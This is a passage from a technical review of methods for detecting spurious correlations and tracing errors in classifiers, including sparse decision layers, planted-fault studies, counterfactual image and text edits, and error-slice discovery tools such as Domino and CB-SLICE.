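Showing pairs of classes also limits which faults the study can find. The sparse layer has 20,000 to 30,000 nonzero weights across 2,048 features, so each feature has nonzero weights for 10 to 15 classes on average, and most features are probably eligible. But a cue useful for only one class, such as a shop's watermark on photographs of one product, may be missed because no second class uses it. The study can also miss a fault when a feature has several meanings. If a feature responds to snow in one class and to dogs in the other, workers may correctly answer that the six images have no common pattern, and the link with snow will go unnoticed.

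### Object and surroundings

Researchers disagree about what makes a correlation spurious. In statistics, the term means a correlation that comes from chance or a third factor rather than a causal link. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, reviewed 65 papers and found that very few relied on a formal causal definition. Researchers instead objected to correlations that were irrelevant to the task, failed on new data, differed from what a person would use, or caused social or ethical harm. Wong and colleagues' question about object and surroundings mainly tests relevance. It would not work for Toxic-BERT, because comments have no object or background and the main objection is the harm to people whose comments the model wrongly flags.

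Even for photographs, the question misses faults within the object. A network that recognizes goldfish by their orange colour will fail on white ones, but a worker would correctly say that the colour is part of the fish. This gap is serious because colours and shapes were the most common patterns in the study. A medical network could also rely on ink that a doctor drew on a lesion, and a worker might easily mistake the ink for part of the lesion.

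Under this question, harmless uses of context also count as faults. People use context too, and it is reasonable for a network to treat water as some evidence for a snorkel. Even a correlation that statisticians would call spurious can be useful. Bell and Wang point out that bright nights don't cause large tides, but both depend on the moon, so a model could predict tides fairly well from how bright the night is.

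*Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark for spurious correlations, suggests a more practical criterion. A spurious feature is harmful if it is enough to trigger a class when the object is absent. Water meets this criterion in the goldfish network from the start of this article. An empty tank with a water activation of 1.5, and no orange or fins, scores 1.60 for "goldfish" and −0.40 for "lemon". In a network with 1,000 classes, however, the same feature might not be decisive, because other classes use water and other features affect the scores. The annotators could not judge this because they saw what activated a feature, but not how much it contributed or which classes it competed with. With a cut-off of 5%, some of the features they examined may have had little effect on any prediction.

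Adebayo and colleagues measure this effect with a spurious score. They take inputs that the model does not assign to class *k*, add the suspected cue *c*, and calculate how often the prediction changes to *k*:

$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(\text{prediction for } x + c \text{ is } k \;\big|\; \text{prediction for } x \text{ is not } k\big)$$

They call a model spurious if its score is above 0.85, and normal if its scores for all the cues and classes tested are below 0.1. The experiment with "christianity" is nearly the same test, restricted to toxic comments that the model had labelled correctly. Sparse Debiased-BERT scores 0.744, well above the range for a normal model. Pasting the suspected pattern into images serves the same purpose.

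### Faults that nobody suspects

A score like this requires someone to suspect a particular signal already. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations can reveal such a signal, using three datasets: hand X-rays labelled by bone age, knee X-rays labelled by severity of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training images of a single class, so that the network would learn to rely on that signal.

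They first compared saliency maps, using a measure of visual similarity that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. The ranges below cover four kinds of saliency map for the bone-age task.

| Maps compared | Hospital tag | Blurred background |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty model on images with the signal, and an ideal map of the signal | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Faulty and sound models on images with the signal | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |
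| Faulty and sound models on images without the signal | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |

The maps highlighted the tag well but not the blur (first row). However, for images with the tag, a sound model's maps looked moderately similar to a faulty model's, so an engineer could suspect a fault that did not exist. An engineer who does not know about the tag may look only at images without it (last row). On those images, the two models' maps differed considerably for three of the four methods. This difference would rarely help in practice, because the engineer has no sound model for comparison and the maps cannot highlight a missing tag.

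The researchers also tested TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class is to a concept that the user defines with example images. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied them as concepts, but not the blur. When they supplied only medically relevant concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, they could not tell the faulty models from sound ones.

The 200-person study mentioned in the first section used the dog breeds. The table shows the median ratings, from 1 to 5, for whether participants would recommend each model for use.

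| Explanation | Sound model, not warned | Faulty model, not warned | Sound model, warned | Faulty model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Saliency maps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

TCAV was the only method that helped participants who had received a warning. Saliency maps and TCAV were of some use to people without a warning, since the median fell from 4 for the sound model to 3 for the faulty one, but a 3 is unlikely to stop a company from using a model. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) concludes more optimistically that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations. The two papers do not necessarily conflict, because an explanation can contain evidence of a fault that a person fails to notice.

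These results apply only partly to sparse layers. With saliency maps, the engineer has to choose an image that contains the tag, and with TCAV, the engineer has to think of testing the tag as a concept. A sparse layer lists the features for a class regardless of what the engineer suspects. If one of those features responds to the tag, the images that activate it most will probably contain the tag, and the engineer will see it repeatedly. The reversed bias in Debiased-BERT is an encouraging example, although Wong and colleagues already had reason to pay attention to identity words.

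The engineer still has to recognize the pattern and realize it is a problem. A blurred background would be as hard to spot in a row of top images as in a saliency map. The tag might also share a feature with something medically relevant, and then the top images might not show the tag. Wong and colleagues' procedure for ImageNet has another weakness here. Adebayo and colleagues tied each signal to only one class, and a feature that matters to only one class never appears in a pair.

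Some later methods rely less on human inspection. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) explains that automatic methods have to make assumptions about the data instead, for example that it includes a small group of examples without the spurious cue. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) describes a method that needs no such counterexamples. It detects and names spurious correlations by analysing a model's weights, and the paper reports results for images, text and medical data. Salient ImageNet and neural PCA, which both start from a dense layer, still need people to inspect the features.

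*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes detecting spurious correlations as still a significant challenge for current interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders. Sparse autoencoders have shown promise when the spurious feature is simple, but they often fail on data unlike the training data.

Neither Wong et al. nor Adebayo et al. tested whether a sparse layer helps people find a planted fault. The annotators in Wong et al. examined a network whose faults nobody had listed in advance, so the study could not measure how many they missed. A direct test would fit a sparse layer to one of the faulty X-ray models from Adebayo et al. and show the layer's features to people who had not been warned about the tag.

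## Building counterfactual inputs

Annotators linked "snorkel" to water, but this correlation didn't show whether water determines any of the model's answers. A counterfactual input tests this by changing the water and leaving the rest of the photograph alone. Wong and colleagues built counterfactual inputs from film reviews and photographs, using the sparse layer as a guide to what to change.

### Swapping one word

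For text, the suggestions come from each feature's two word clouds, one of words that raise its activation and one of words that lower it. Starting from a sentence that the model has labelled, the algorithm takes four steps:

1. List every pair of a word in the sentence and a feature for which the word counts as evidence for the predicted label. This is the case if the word raises a feature with a positive weight for that label, or lowers a feature with a negative weight.
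2. Pick one of these pairs at random.
3. Pick a random word from the same feature's opposite cloud.
4. Put the new word in place of the old one and run the model again.

In "something likable about the marquis", the word "likable" raises the value of a feature that counts towards "positive". Replacing "likable" with "irritating", a word from the feature's opposite word cloud, lowers the sentence's score from 0.73 to 0.34, below the threshold of 0.5. Changing "marvel" to "failure" in "A marvel like none you've seen" lowers the score from 0.73 to 0.31.

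The procedure is fully automatic and takes little computation, but it does not check grammar. For example, it turned "Slick piece of cross-promotion" into "Hype piece of cross-promotion". It also fails when a sentence contains none of the listed words, which could happen often with a very sparse layer, since five features have only ten clouds of 30 words each. Wong and colleagues therefore compared the two layers only on sentences that could be edited using either layer's word clouds. The edits changed the sparse model's label 73.1% ± 3.0 of the time and the dense model's 52.2% ± 4. The results were similar when they tested each layer on every sentence that could be edited using its own word clouds.

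### Why the sparse layer flips more often

One possible reason is arithmetic. Suppose the score for "positive" exceeds the score for "negative" by 1.0, which gives "positive" a probability of 73%. Several features contribute equally to this margin, each with an activation of 1, and a new word changes only one of those activations, to −2.

| Features sharing the margin | Weight of each | Margin after the swap | Probability of "positive" |
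|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 38% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 67% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 73% |

The swap flips the label when the layer uses two features but has little effect when it uses a hundred. In the last row, 34 of the hundred features would have to move before the label changed. Yet the dense layer flipped about half the time, far more often than the number of features alone would suggest. BERT recomputes all its features when a word changes, so one word can move many of them together.

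The rest of the gap may come from the choice of words. The algorithm accepts any feature whose weight has the right sign, however small, so in a dense layer it will often randomly pick one that hardly affects the label and whose word clouds have little to do with sentiment. The dense model is accurate on ordinary test sentences, so its prediction should probably have changed more than 52% of the time if its substitutions had usually reversed the meaning, although a single negative word cannot always outweigh the rest of a review.

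Running each layer's edited sentences through both models would separate the two explanations. The paper comes closest to this in the "christianity" experiment, where both models were given the same edit. The gap between them was 12 points, compared with 21 for the reviews. The tasks and networks differ, so this is only weak evidence that a sparse layer is more sensitive than a dense one to the same word and that word choice adds to the difference.

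Wong and colleagues conclude that a sparse layer makes it easier to find features with a causal link to the prediction. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because swapping a word changes many features, any of which could have changed the prediction. Changing only the chosen feature's activation in the decision layer would test that feature. A useful baseline would replace a positive word with a random negative one from a dictionary, without consulting any features.

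### Flips that are not faults

Swapping words shows which ones the model responds to, but many of the resulting changes in its prediction are correct. A review that describes "a failure like none you've seen" is negative, so the model is right to change its answer. An edit can reveal a spurious correlation only if it leaves the correct label unchanged, as adding "christianity" to an abusive comment does.

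*UNMASK* (2026) describes a method for text classifiers that looks for such edits from the start. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns that recur but are not logically necessary for the task. It must also write each pattern as a true-or-false test that a program can run on any text, so that later steps don't depend on the language model to detect the pattern. A second language model then writes the counterfactual edits. This approach can propose patterns of sentence structure that a word cloud would miss. But the proposals come from the data, so many may have no effect on the classifier, whereas a sparse layer starts from features that the classifier uses.

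### Pasting a pattern into a photograph

For ImageNet, Wong and colleagues started with patterns that annotators had judged spurious and chose photographs from other classes. They marked a region of each photograph by hand for the pattern to fill, collected pictures of the pattern from search engines, and blended the two images within that region. Adding a chain-link fence changed the sparse model's prediction to "ballplayer", and adding water changed it to "snorkel".

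These edits avoid the problem with the film reviews, because adding water to a photograph of something else does not make it a photograph of a snorkel. The network's new answers are also specific. Pasting anything into a photograph may cause an error, but there are 999 wrong classes, and an error caused by the pasting alone would rarely match the class that the annotators' finding predicts.

It is less clear how often this works. Wong and colleagues report consistent success only with the sparse model, and they show selected examples without giving a success rate for either model. They also don't report a control that pastes an unrelated pattern, such as sand, into the same regions. The examples therefore show that the links exist in the sparse model, but not how strong they are or how much of the original network's behaviour they explain.

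Pasting also creates images unlike most real photographs, with visible seams and mismatched lighting. Real photographs of water without a snorkel would avoid these problems, but they differ from one another in many other ways. Later methods try to make the single controlled change look more natural, or avoid making an image at all.

### Adding a concept inside the network

Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2021), in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, edit the deep features instead of the photograph. They first build a bank of 170 concepts, such as snow, stripes, blurriness and greenness. For each concept, they collect 100 images that show it and 100 that don't, and fit a linear classifier that separates the two groups by their deep features. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary represents the concept. They keep only the concepts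 whose classifiers are at least 70% accurate on new images, which leaves 168.

Given a misclassified image, the method looks for the smallest mixture of concepts that would correct the answer:

$$\min_{a}\; \ell\Big(y,\; f + \sum_i a_i c_i\Big) + \alpha\,\lVert a\rVert_1 + \beta\,\lVert a\rVert_2$$

Here *f* is the list of deep features, *y* is the correct class, $c_i$ is the direction of concept *i*, and $a_i$ is how much of it to add. The loss $\ell$ measures how badly the decision layer classifies the edited features. The penalty is much like the elastic net's, so the explanation includes only a few concepts. Limits on each $a_i$ prevent the method from adding snow to a picture that already has snow, or more snow than any training image contains.

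To test the method, Abid and colleagues trained 20 animal classifiers with planted faults. In one, every dog in the training data appeared with snow, so the model failed to recognize dogs without it. They gave each model 50 misclassified images that lacked the planted cue and checked whether the method ranked the cue among its top three concepts. It did so in 95% of cases on average, against 73% for an earlier method, CoCoX. The cue ranked that high in only 4% of cases for a control model without the planted fault, so the method was not simply picking out whatever the photographs lacked. It took less than 0.3 seconds per image on an ordinary processor.

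The result is impressive, but as with TCAV, the engineer has to supply the right concept. If snow is missing from the concept bank, the method returns related concepts that hint at it.

A further limitation comes from where the edit takes place. When it happens just before the decision layer, its effect on the score of class *k* follows from the weights:

$$\Delta s_k = a_i \sum_j W_{kj}\, c_{ij}$$

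This shows what the decision layer would do if adding snow changed the features in exactly the direction $c_i$. Real snow might change them differently, and nobody can tell by looking at the edited features whether a photograph could produce them. The method is therefore more useful for finding possible explanations than for confirming them.

### Editing photographs with diffusion models

Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step. A written instruction can steer this process to alter an existing photograph, producing a new image to inspect. *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) automates the test. One model captions a photograph, a language model changes one part of the caption, such as the background or an adjective, and a diffusion model edits the photograph to match. A filter rejects caption edits that change the words naming the correct class.

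Prabhu and colleagues criticize earlier debugging tools, including sparse layers, for explaining failures without testing the explanations, though the pasted fences and water are at least a small test. They used a diffusion model to edit photographs from 15 ImageNet classes for which models are known to rely on context. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 79.9% to 74.0% on the edited photographs. It stayed at 79.9% on copies that the diffusion model had reconstructed without edits, so reconstruction alone did not lower accuracy. One fault they found was that "dog sled" predictions depended on the breed of dog.

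Fifteen people rated 50 of the edited images. They gave 4.2 out of 5 for realism, 3.7 for carrying out the requested edit and 4.5 for making only relevant changes. Background edits, the most useful kind for finding spurious background cues, scored only 3.3 for carrying out the request, because the editor sometimes altered the wrong region. The raters thought the original label still fitted 95% of the images. If the label is wrong for the other 5%, and the model would otherwise have got four fifths of them right, wrong labels could account for about four of the 5.8 points by which ResNet-50's accuracy fell.

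Some methods use the classifier to guide the edit, searching for the smallest realistic change that flips its prediction. These searches don't require a prior guess about which feature matters, but they can produce an adversarial change, a faint pattern that exploits a quirk of one network. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that such a flip reveals nothing about the concepts a model relies on.

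Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, measured how common this is. They trained a second network, with a different random initialization, to imitate the classifier, then checked whether each successful edit also flipped the second network's prediction. The table shows their results for a smile detector trained on faces in which a copyright tag tended to accompany smiles. The last column is 100% when an edit changes a single attribute and 0% when it changes all of them equally.

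| Method | Edits that flipped the classifier | Flips that also fooled the copy | Concentration of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 34.0% | 55.9% | 29.3% |
| DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% | 4.3% |
| FastDiME | 57.5% | 14.8% | 7.9% |
| SCE | 94.0% | 100.0% | 72.5% |

Only about 11% of DiME's attempts changed both networks' predictions, despite its high flip rate. SCE, the paper's own method, searches with the help of an imitation network, which may give it an advantage when another imitation network is used to check the results. The rates also vary by task. On an ordinary smile detector, at least 78% of each method's flips also changed the copy's prediction. A flip rate alone is therefore weak evidence that an edit is meaningful, and a second network is an easy way to check.

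### What else the edit changed

An engineer who already suspects a pattern can ask a generative model for an edit that tests it, at low cost. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports generating 3,880 images for about $310 to verify 194 suspected spurious correlations in models that answer questions about pictures. Unwanted changes are a harder problem than cost, because generative models have learned correlations of their own and may add or remove more than the engineer asked for.

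In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) use a system that adds a disease to a healthy chest X-ray to see whether a diagnostic model also raises its predictions for other diseases. A radiologist and a radiology resident each examined 400 edited images without knowing what the system had been asked to add. They judged 745 of the 800 realistic. For six conditions, the requested finding was present in 89 to 99% of images. For emphysema and lung nodules, it was present in only 76% and 70%, so the researchers dropped both from the rest of the study.

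The system also made unrequested changes. An enlarged heart appeared in 92% of images when the system was asked to add fluid in the lungs, which is medically plausible, but it also appeared in 35 to 50% of images for every other condition. Cooke and colleagues found that adding one disease raised the models' predictions for all the others, and interpreted this as a shortcut. But some of the raised predictions for an enlarged heart may have been correct, because the editor had added one. The realism score may also be too high, since the readers saw no real X-rays for comparison. *Beyond Target Scores* (2026), which measures unintended changes in edited medical images, warns against treating such images as causal counterfactuals.

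An unintended change to an input can hide a real fault or make it look as if there is one when there isn't. In the goldfish network from the start of this article, removing only the water changes the prediction from "goldfish" to "lemon", with scores of 2.55 for "goldfish" and 2.75 for "lemon". If an editor removes the water but also sharpens the fins, raising their activation from 0.5 to 0.8, "goldfish" scores 3.00 and "lemon" 2.60. The prediction stays "goldfish", and the engineer wrongly concludes that the network does not depend on water.

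*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) describes an automatic check for edits made with the image editors FLUX.2 and Gemini Image. A program outlines the object that should change, then requires enough change inside the outline and very little outside it. This would catch an editor that redrew the whole scene, but not one that replaced a seagull with a pigeon and also changed its pose. Comparing the deep features before and after the edit could catch some of the changes this check misses. In the goldfish example, it would reveal that the fins had changed too.

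In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) use a sparse linear model to choose which features to edit. An L1 penalty selects the few features, out of 6,144 from a sparse autoencoder, that best predict a classifier's scores. For each selected feature, they calculate which images would change class if the feature moved to the edge of its normal range, and a diffusion model generates the edited versions. They count an edit only if it changes the original classifier's prediction and moves the selected feature in the intended direction.

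They tried this on a classifier that they had deliberately made to rely on jets of water when distinguishing fireboats from lifeboats. The sparse linear model predicted that changing the water-jet feature would flip the classification of 444 images. The real classifier flipped on 109 of the drawn images, and 92 passed both checks. For a feature with the unhelpful automatic label "hertfordshire", the linear model predicted 309 flips, but only 4 passed. The sparse model was useful for finding features that might matter but poor at identifying which ones did. A sparse decision layer should do better because it uses the original network's own features, while this linear model used features from a different network.

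The same method found that a classifier separating freight cars from passenger cars relies on rail tracks, a shortcut nobody had reported before. Forty edits passed both checks, but many recomposed the whole scene instead of adding rails, and often left no car in the picture. On real photographs with tracks, the classifier got only 1 of 28 freight cars and 1 of 17 passenger cars wrong, so a pattern can flip the predictions on dozens of edited images and still cause very few of a model's mistakes in use.

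## Tracing misclassifications to features

Building a counterfactual input starts with a suspected pattern. An engineer can also start with a photograph that the model got wrong and ask which feature was responsible. In a linear layer, the answer takes one subtraction per feature. Wong and colleagues give each feature the score

$$d_j = f_j\,(W_{pj} - W_{tj})$$

where $f_j$ is the activation of feature *j*, *p* is the class that the model predicted and *t* is the true class. The score is the feature's contribution to the wrong class minus its contribution to the right one. A feature with a large positive score pushed the model towards the error, and one with a negative score pulled it back.

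Suppose the goldfish network has a fourth feature, which responds to pitted peel, and the input is a photograph of a lemon in a glass of water. The biases are still −0.2 for "goldfish" and 0.2 for "lemon".

| | Activation | Weight for "goldfish" | Weight for "lemon" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange colour | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 | −0.40 |
| Fins | 0.1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.20 |
| Water | 1.5 | 1.2 | −0.4 | 2.40 |
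| Pitted peel | 0.8 | −0.5 | 1.3 | −1.44 |

The network predicts "goldfish" over "lemon", 2.35 to 1.99. The margin of 0.36 is the sum of the four feature scores plus the difference between the biases. Setting a feature to zero subtracts its score from the margin, and only the water feature's score is large enough to reverse the result. Without that feature, "lemon" scores higher, 2.59 to 0.55. Water is therefore the problematic feature, meaning the single feature whose removal corrects the error.

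With two classes, if removing the top-scoring feature does not correct an error, removing any other single feature won't either. With 1,000 classes, removing the top feature may make a third class score highest. If the engineer has standardized the features, setting one to zero sets it to its average instead of removing the pattern.

### How often one feature is enough

Wong and colleagues give two figures for how often a misclassification can be traced to a single feature. In the main text, the figure is over 30% of the sparse model's ImageNet errors, but they don't name the network. In the appendix, it is 26%, or 5,673 images, for the sparse robust ResNet-50 used in a study with annotators. The higher figure may refer to the standard ResNet-50, which would explain the difference.

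Either figure is high for a model with dozens of features per class, but a narrow margin makes an error easy to reverse. If the lemon class had trailed by 0.1 instead of 0.36, removing the fin feature would also have corrected the error, although that feature is barely active. Several features could then pass the test, so calling one of them the cause would be arbitrary. Wong and colleagues do not report the margins of the 5,673 errors, which would show how many were near ties.

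They also give no figure for the dense layer. A single feature should be enough to flip a prediction less often there, because each of the 2,048 features usually contributes only a little, but near ties would still flip. Without that comparison, the result does not show how much easier a sparse layer makes it to trace errors.

Even if removing a feature corrects one error, deleting it from the network may break other predictions. The water feature causes the error on the lemon, but the network also relies on it to recognize the goldfish in its tank. To judge a repair, an engineer would have to count both the errors it fixes and the correct predictions it breaks.

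The sparse model makes some errors that the original network does not. The sparse layer used here is about 3.6 points less accurate than the robust network's dense one. It misclassifies about 21,000 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, and the original must get roughly 1,800 or more of those right.

### Whether people can see the cause

A problematic feature is more useful if a person can see what in the photograph activated it. Wong and colleagues tested whether people could do so on 1,330 of the 5,673 images. Annotators saw a misclassified photograph and two synthesized images, but were not told the true or predicted class. One synthesized image showed the feature with the lowest score, which most supported the true class. The other showed, with equal probability, either the problematic feature or a control feature drawn at random from all 2,048. Annotators selected every pattern that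 matched the photograph and, if they selected both, said which matched better. As in the earlier studies, five people voted on each task.

| Feature shown beside the true class's top feature | Matches the photograph | Better match of the two |
|---|---|---|
| Problematic feature | 70.70% ± 3.62 | 60.12% ± 3.77 |
| Random feature | 16.63% ± 2.91 | 10.58% ± 2.35 |

The control shows that annotators did not simply see a match between any photograph and any synthesized image. They usually judged the true class's top feature a better match for the photograph than a random one, yet in most cases they chose the problematic feature over it. The 70.70% figure does not directly measure how often people saw the pattern, because the instructions required annotators to select at least one image, even if neither matched, and discouraged them from selecting both.

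A random feature is also a weak control because it will often be barely active in the photograph, whereas a problematic feature must be active enough to change the prediction. The study therefore supports the claim that people can recognize what activates a strongly active feature on a robust network, but it does not show that they can distinguish the problematic feature from other strongly active features that had no part in the error. A stronger control would use a feature with a similar activation but little weight for either class.

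All the photographs came from the 26% of errors that a single feature explains. When several features contribute to an error, annotators would have to recognize several patterns and weigh them against each other, and they might do much worse. Annotators in the study also judged only whether a pattern was present, not why the model had gone wrong or how to fix it.

Even so, checking whether the pattern is in the photograph helps to locate the fault. If it is, the feature extractor detected it correctly, and the problem lies in how the decision layer uses it or in the images that layer was trained on. Wong and colleagues traced one error to a feature for red tips and suggested adding training images of maracas without red tips. If the pattern isn't there, the feature is unreliable, and changing the mix of training images for that class may not help.

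### Errors that are not the model's

A third possibility is that the label is wrong. Suppose a photograph shows a pier with a suspension bridge behind it, ImageNet's label is "pier", and the model predicts "suspension bridge". The problematic feature might respond to cables, and annotators would rightly say that it matches the photograph. Their answers therefore can't be used to tell whether the model was misled or made a reasonable prediction for an ambiguous image.

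Such images are common in ImageNet. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) describes a re-annotation of 625 of the 1,000 classes, in which about 5% of images had no correct ImageNet label. If that rate held for the whole validation set, these images could account for at most 2,500 errors, or about 12% of the sparse robust model's errors. For a model with 80% accuracy, the limit would be 25%. Images that fit several labels but have only one would add to both figures.

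Checking for wrong labels matters more as models improve. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examines ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of images that an earlier model got wrong. For the five most accurate of 103 models, 42 to 48% of errors fell on images flagged as mislabeled. The benchmark concentrates bad labels, so the share on ordinary ImageNet should be lower. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) presents ReImageNet, a corrected version of the ImageNet validation set that allows several labels per image. An engineer can check a model's errors against it before looking for their causes.

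### Classes that share features

Wong and colleagues also found that the model confused two classes significantly more often when they shared more features in the sparse layer. They measured confusion by how often the model mistook one class for the other, taking the higher rate of the two directions. The robust model, for example, confuses piers and suspension bridges in 16% of cases in one direction and 24% in the other, and Wong and colleagues show five features that the two classes share. By comparison, two classes that each drew 39 features at random from 2,048 would share fewer than one on average.

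This correlation does not mean that the shared features cause each error. A feature with the same weight for both classes scores zero in the formula above, so it cannot favour one class over the other. It raises both above the remaining 998, and the choice between them depends on the features whose weights differ. The shared features thus explain why pier and bridge are the two leading classes, but the model's wrong choice comes from the problematic feature. Objects that look alike will also share features and be hard to tell apart, whichever layer is used.

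### From single errors to groups

A cause found in one photograph may apply only to that photograph. The network might fail on just this lemon in a glass, or on every lemon in a drink, and only the second would justify collecting new training data. One way to find out is to count how often each feature is the problematic one across all errors, but Wong and colleagues do not report this count. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly ranks features from a sparse autoencoder by their relationship with a text classifier's errors. Barlow, an earlier tool, finds features linked to failures without a sparse layer.

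Other methods start with the images instead of the features. They search for groups of similar images on which the model performs poorly, which researchers call error slices. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of models that detect collapsed lungs by the chest drains used to treat them. These models often miss patients who don't have a drain yet, and hospital records may not show which patients those are.

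Domino finds such groups in three steps. It first uses a model such as CLIP, which represents images and text in the same space, to turn each image into a list of numbers, its embedding. It then fits a mixture model, which assumes that every image came from one of several hidden groups. The fit looks for groups that make the data as probable as possible, where the probability of one image is proportional to

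$$\sum_j P(j)\; P(z \mid j)\; \big[P(y \mid j)\; P(\hat y \mid j)\big]^{\omega}$$

Here $P(j)$ is the share of images in group *j*, *z* is the embedding, *y* is the true class and $\hat y$ is the model's prediction. A small ω groups images that look alike, while a larger ω groups images with the same kind of error, such as empty skies that the model labels "bird".

Finally, Domino describes each group in words. It averages the group's embeddings, subtracts the average for the group's most common class, and picks the phrase whose embedding best matches the remainder. If that class is birds, the subtraction removes what birds have in common, so that the phrase describes what sets the group apart from other birds.

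To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 cases, each with a known group on which the model did poorly, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Some groups were rare in the training data, some had unusually many wrong labels, and some broke a correlation the model had learned. Domino found 36% of the groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. The researchers warn that a tool like this can give a false sense of security, since a model may be failing on groups the tool missed.

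Domino is weakest on the cases most relevant to spurious correlations. On photographs where the model had learned a misleading correlation, Domino's mixture model did worse than a naive method that only sorts images by true and predicted class. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) reports that, across 886 of these public test cases, Domino usually beat an older method called Spotlight, but not on the correlation cases.

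The same tests offer some support for using the classifier's own features. With trained models, replacing CLIP's embeddings with the classifier's deep features lowered precision by nearly 15 points on photographs. The drop was much smaller for correlations, probably because a classifier has to represent any cue it relies on. Deep features thus capture the cues a model uses better than they capture the full contents of an image.

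### Whether the groups are real

Even when a group of errors look alike, people can draw the wrong conclusion from them. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 computer science students sets of 20 images and asked them to describe where an object detector failed. They then collected new images that fitted each description. They counted a description as correct if the detector's accuracy on those images was at least 20 points below its accuracy for that kind of object.

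| Images shown | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Groups found by Domino | 73% |
| Groups found by PlaneSpot, a similar method | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. As the last row shows, about two thirds of the conclusions people drew from reading errors one at a time were wrong. Descriptions were not more reliable when they fitted many images. Of those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions based on discovered groups. Because the methods select errors, a group can consist of misclassified photographs of broccoli on pizza even if the model classifies most such photographs correctly. All three viewers gave the same description for only a quarter of the groups.

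In the most thorough recent test on real data, *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to detect enlarged hearts in chest X-rays and applied a simplified Domino to 22,281 test images. This version forms groups without using the true labels, so a hospital could run it on new patients. It produced 15 groups, and the researchers compared each with recorded facts about the patients and images. In the table, sensitivity is the share of enlarged hearts that the model detected, and specificity is the share of other images that it cleared.

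| Group | What distinguishes it | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All test images | | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.94 |
| A5 | High scores for an enlarged heart | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| A10 | Pacemakers, high scores and other factors | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| A0 | Men with a high body mass index | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| A6 | Nothing identified | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.96 |

Accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across the discovered groups, compared with 0.80 to 0.94 across groups defined by sex, age, race, type of image and other recorded facts. Bissoto and colleagues conclude that the method reveals gaps that ordinary checks miss. For example, the model detects only a tenth of enlarged hearts in heavy men, though its accuracy for this group looks good because most of them don't have the condition.

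The comparison makes the method look better than it is, however, because the groups depend partly on the model's own predictions. In group A5, the model nearly always predicts an enlarged heart, which makes high sensitivity and low specificity almost inevitable. Judging from the figures, about 61% of the group had the condition, so the model's accuracy of 0.61 there mostly measures how often its confident positive predictions were correct. This is useful, but an engineer could also learn it by sorting the images by the model's score.

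The researchers noticed the pacemakers in group A10 and retrained the model to do better on that group, and balanced accuracy on images with pacemakers rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. Only 200 test images had pacemaker annotations, so the difference could be chance. In a separate check, they planted a hospital tag and bright vertical lines in the X-rays, and the method separated all four combinations without any information about either signal. This is encouraging because people in Adebayo and colleagues' study struggled to notice similar planted signals without a warning. But the planted signals were designed to affect the model strongly, and the researchers could not explain several of the real groups even with extensive patient records. Replacing CLIP with a medical version gave similar gaps but groups with different characteristics, so the groups depend on the embedding as well as on the model's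 faults.

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses a method closer to a sparse decision layer, grouping errors by the inputs to the final layer. It works with concept bottleneck models, in which the final layer receives only named concepts. The method selects the concepts that most affect the answer on misclassified images and groups the errors by the model's scores for those concepts. It then describes each group by the concepts that, if changed, would do most to move an image out of it. The paper compares CB-SLICE with methods including Domino, the older GEORGE, and HiBug2, which defines groups by combinations of tags such as colour and pose. For each known weak group, it takes the best-matching discovered group and measures what share of the discovered group's ten most typical images belong to the known group.

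| Dataset | Domino | GEORGE | HiBug2 | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds on land or water | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| Faces | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Sums of two handwritten digits | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.95 |

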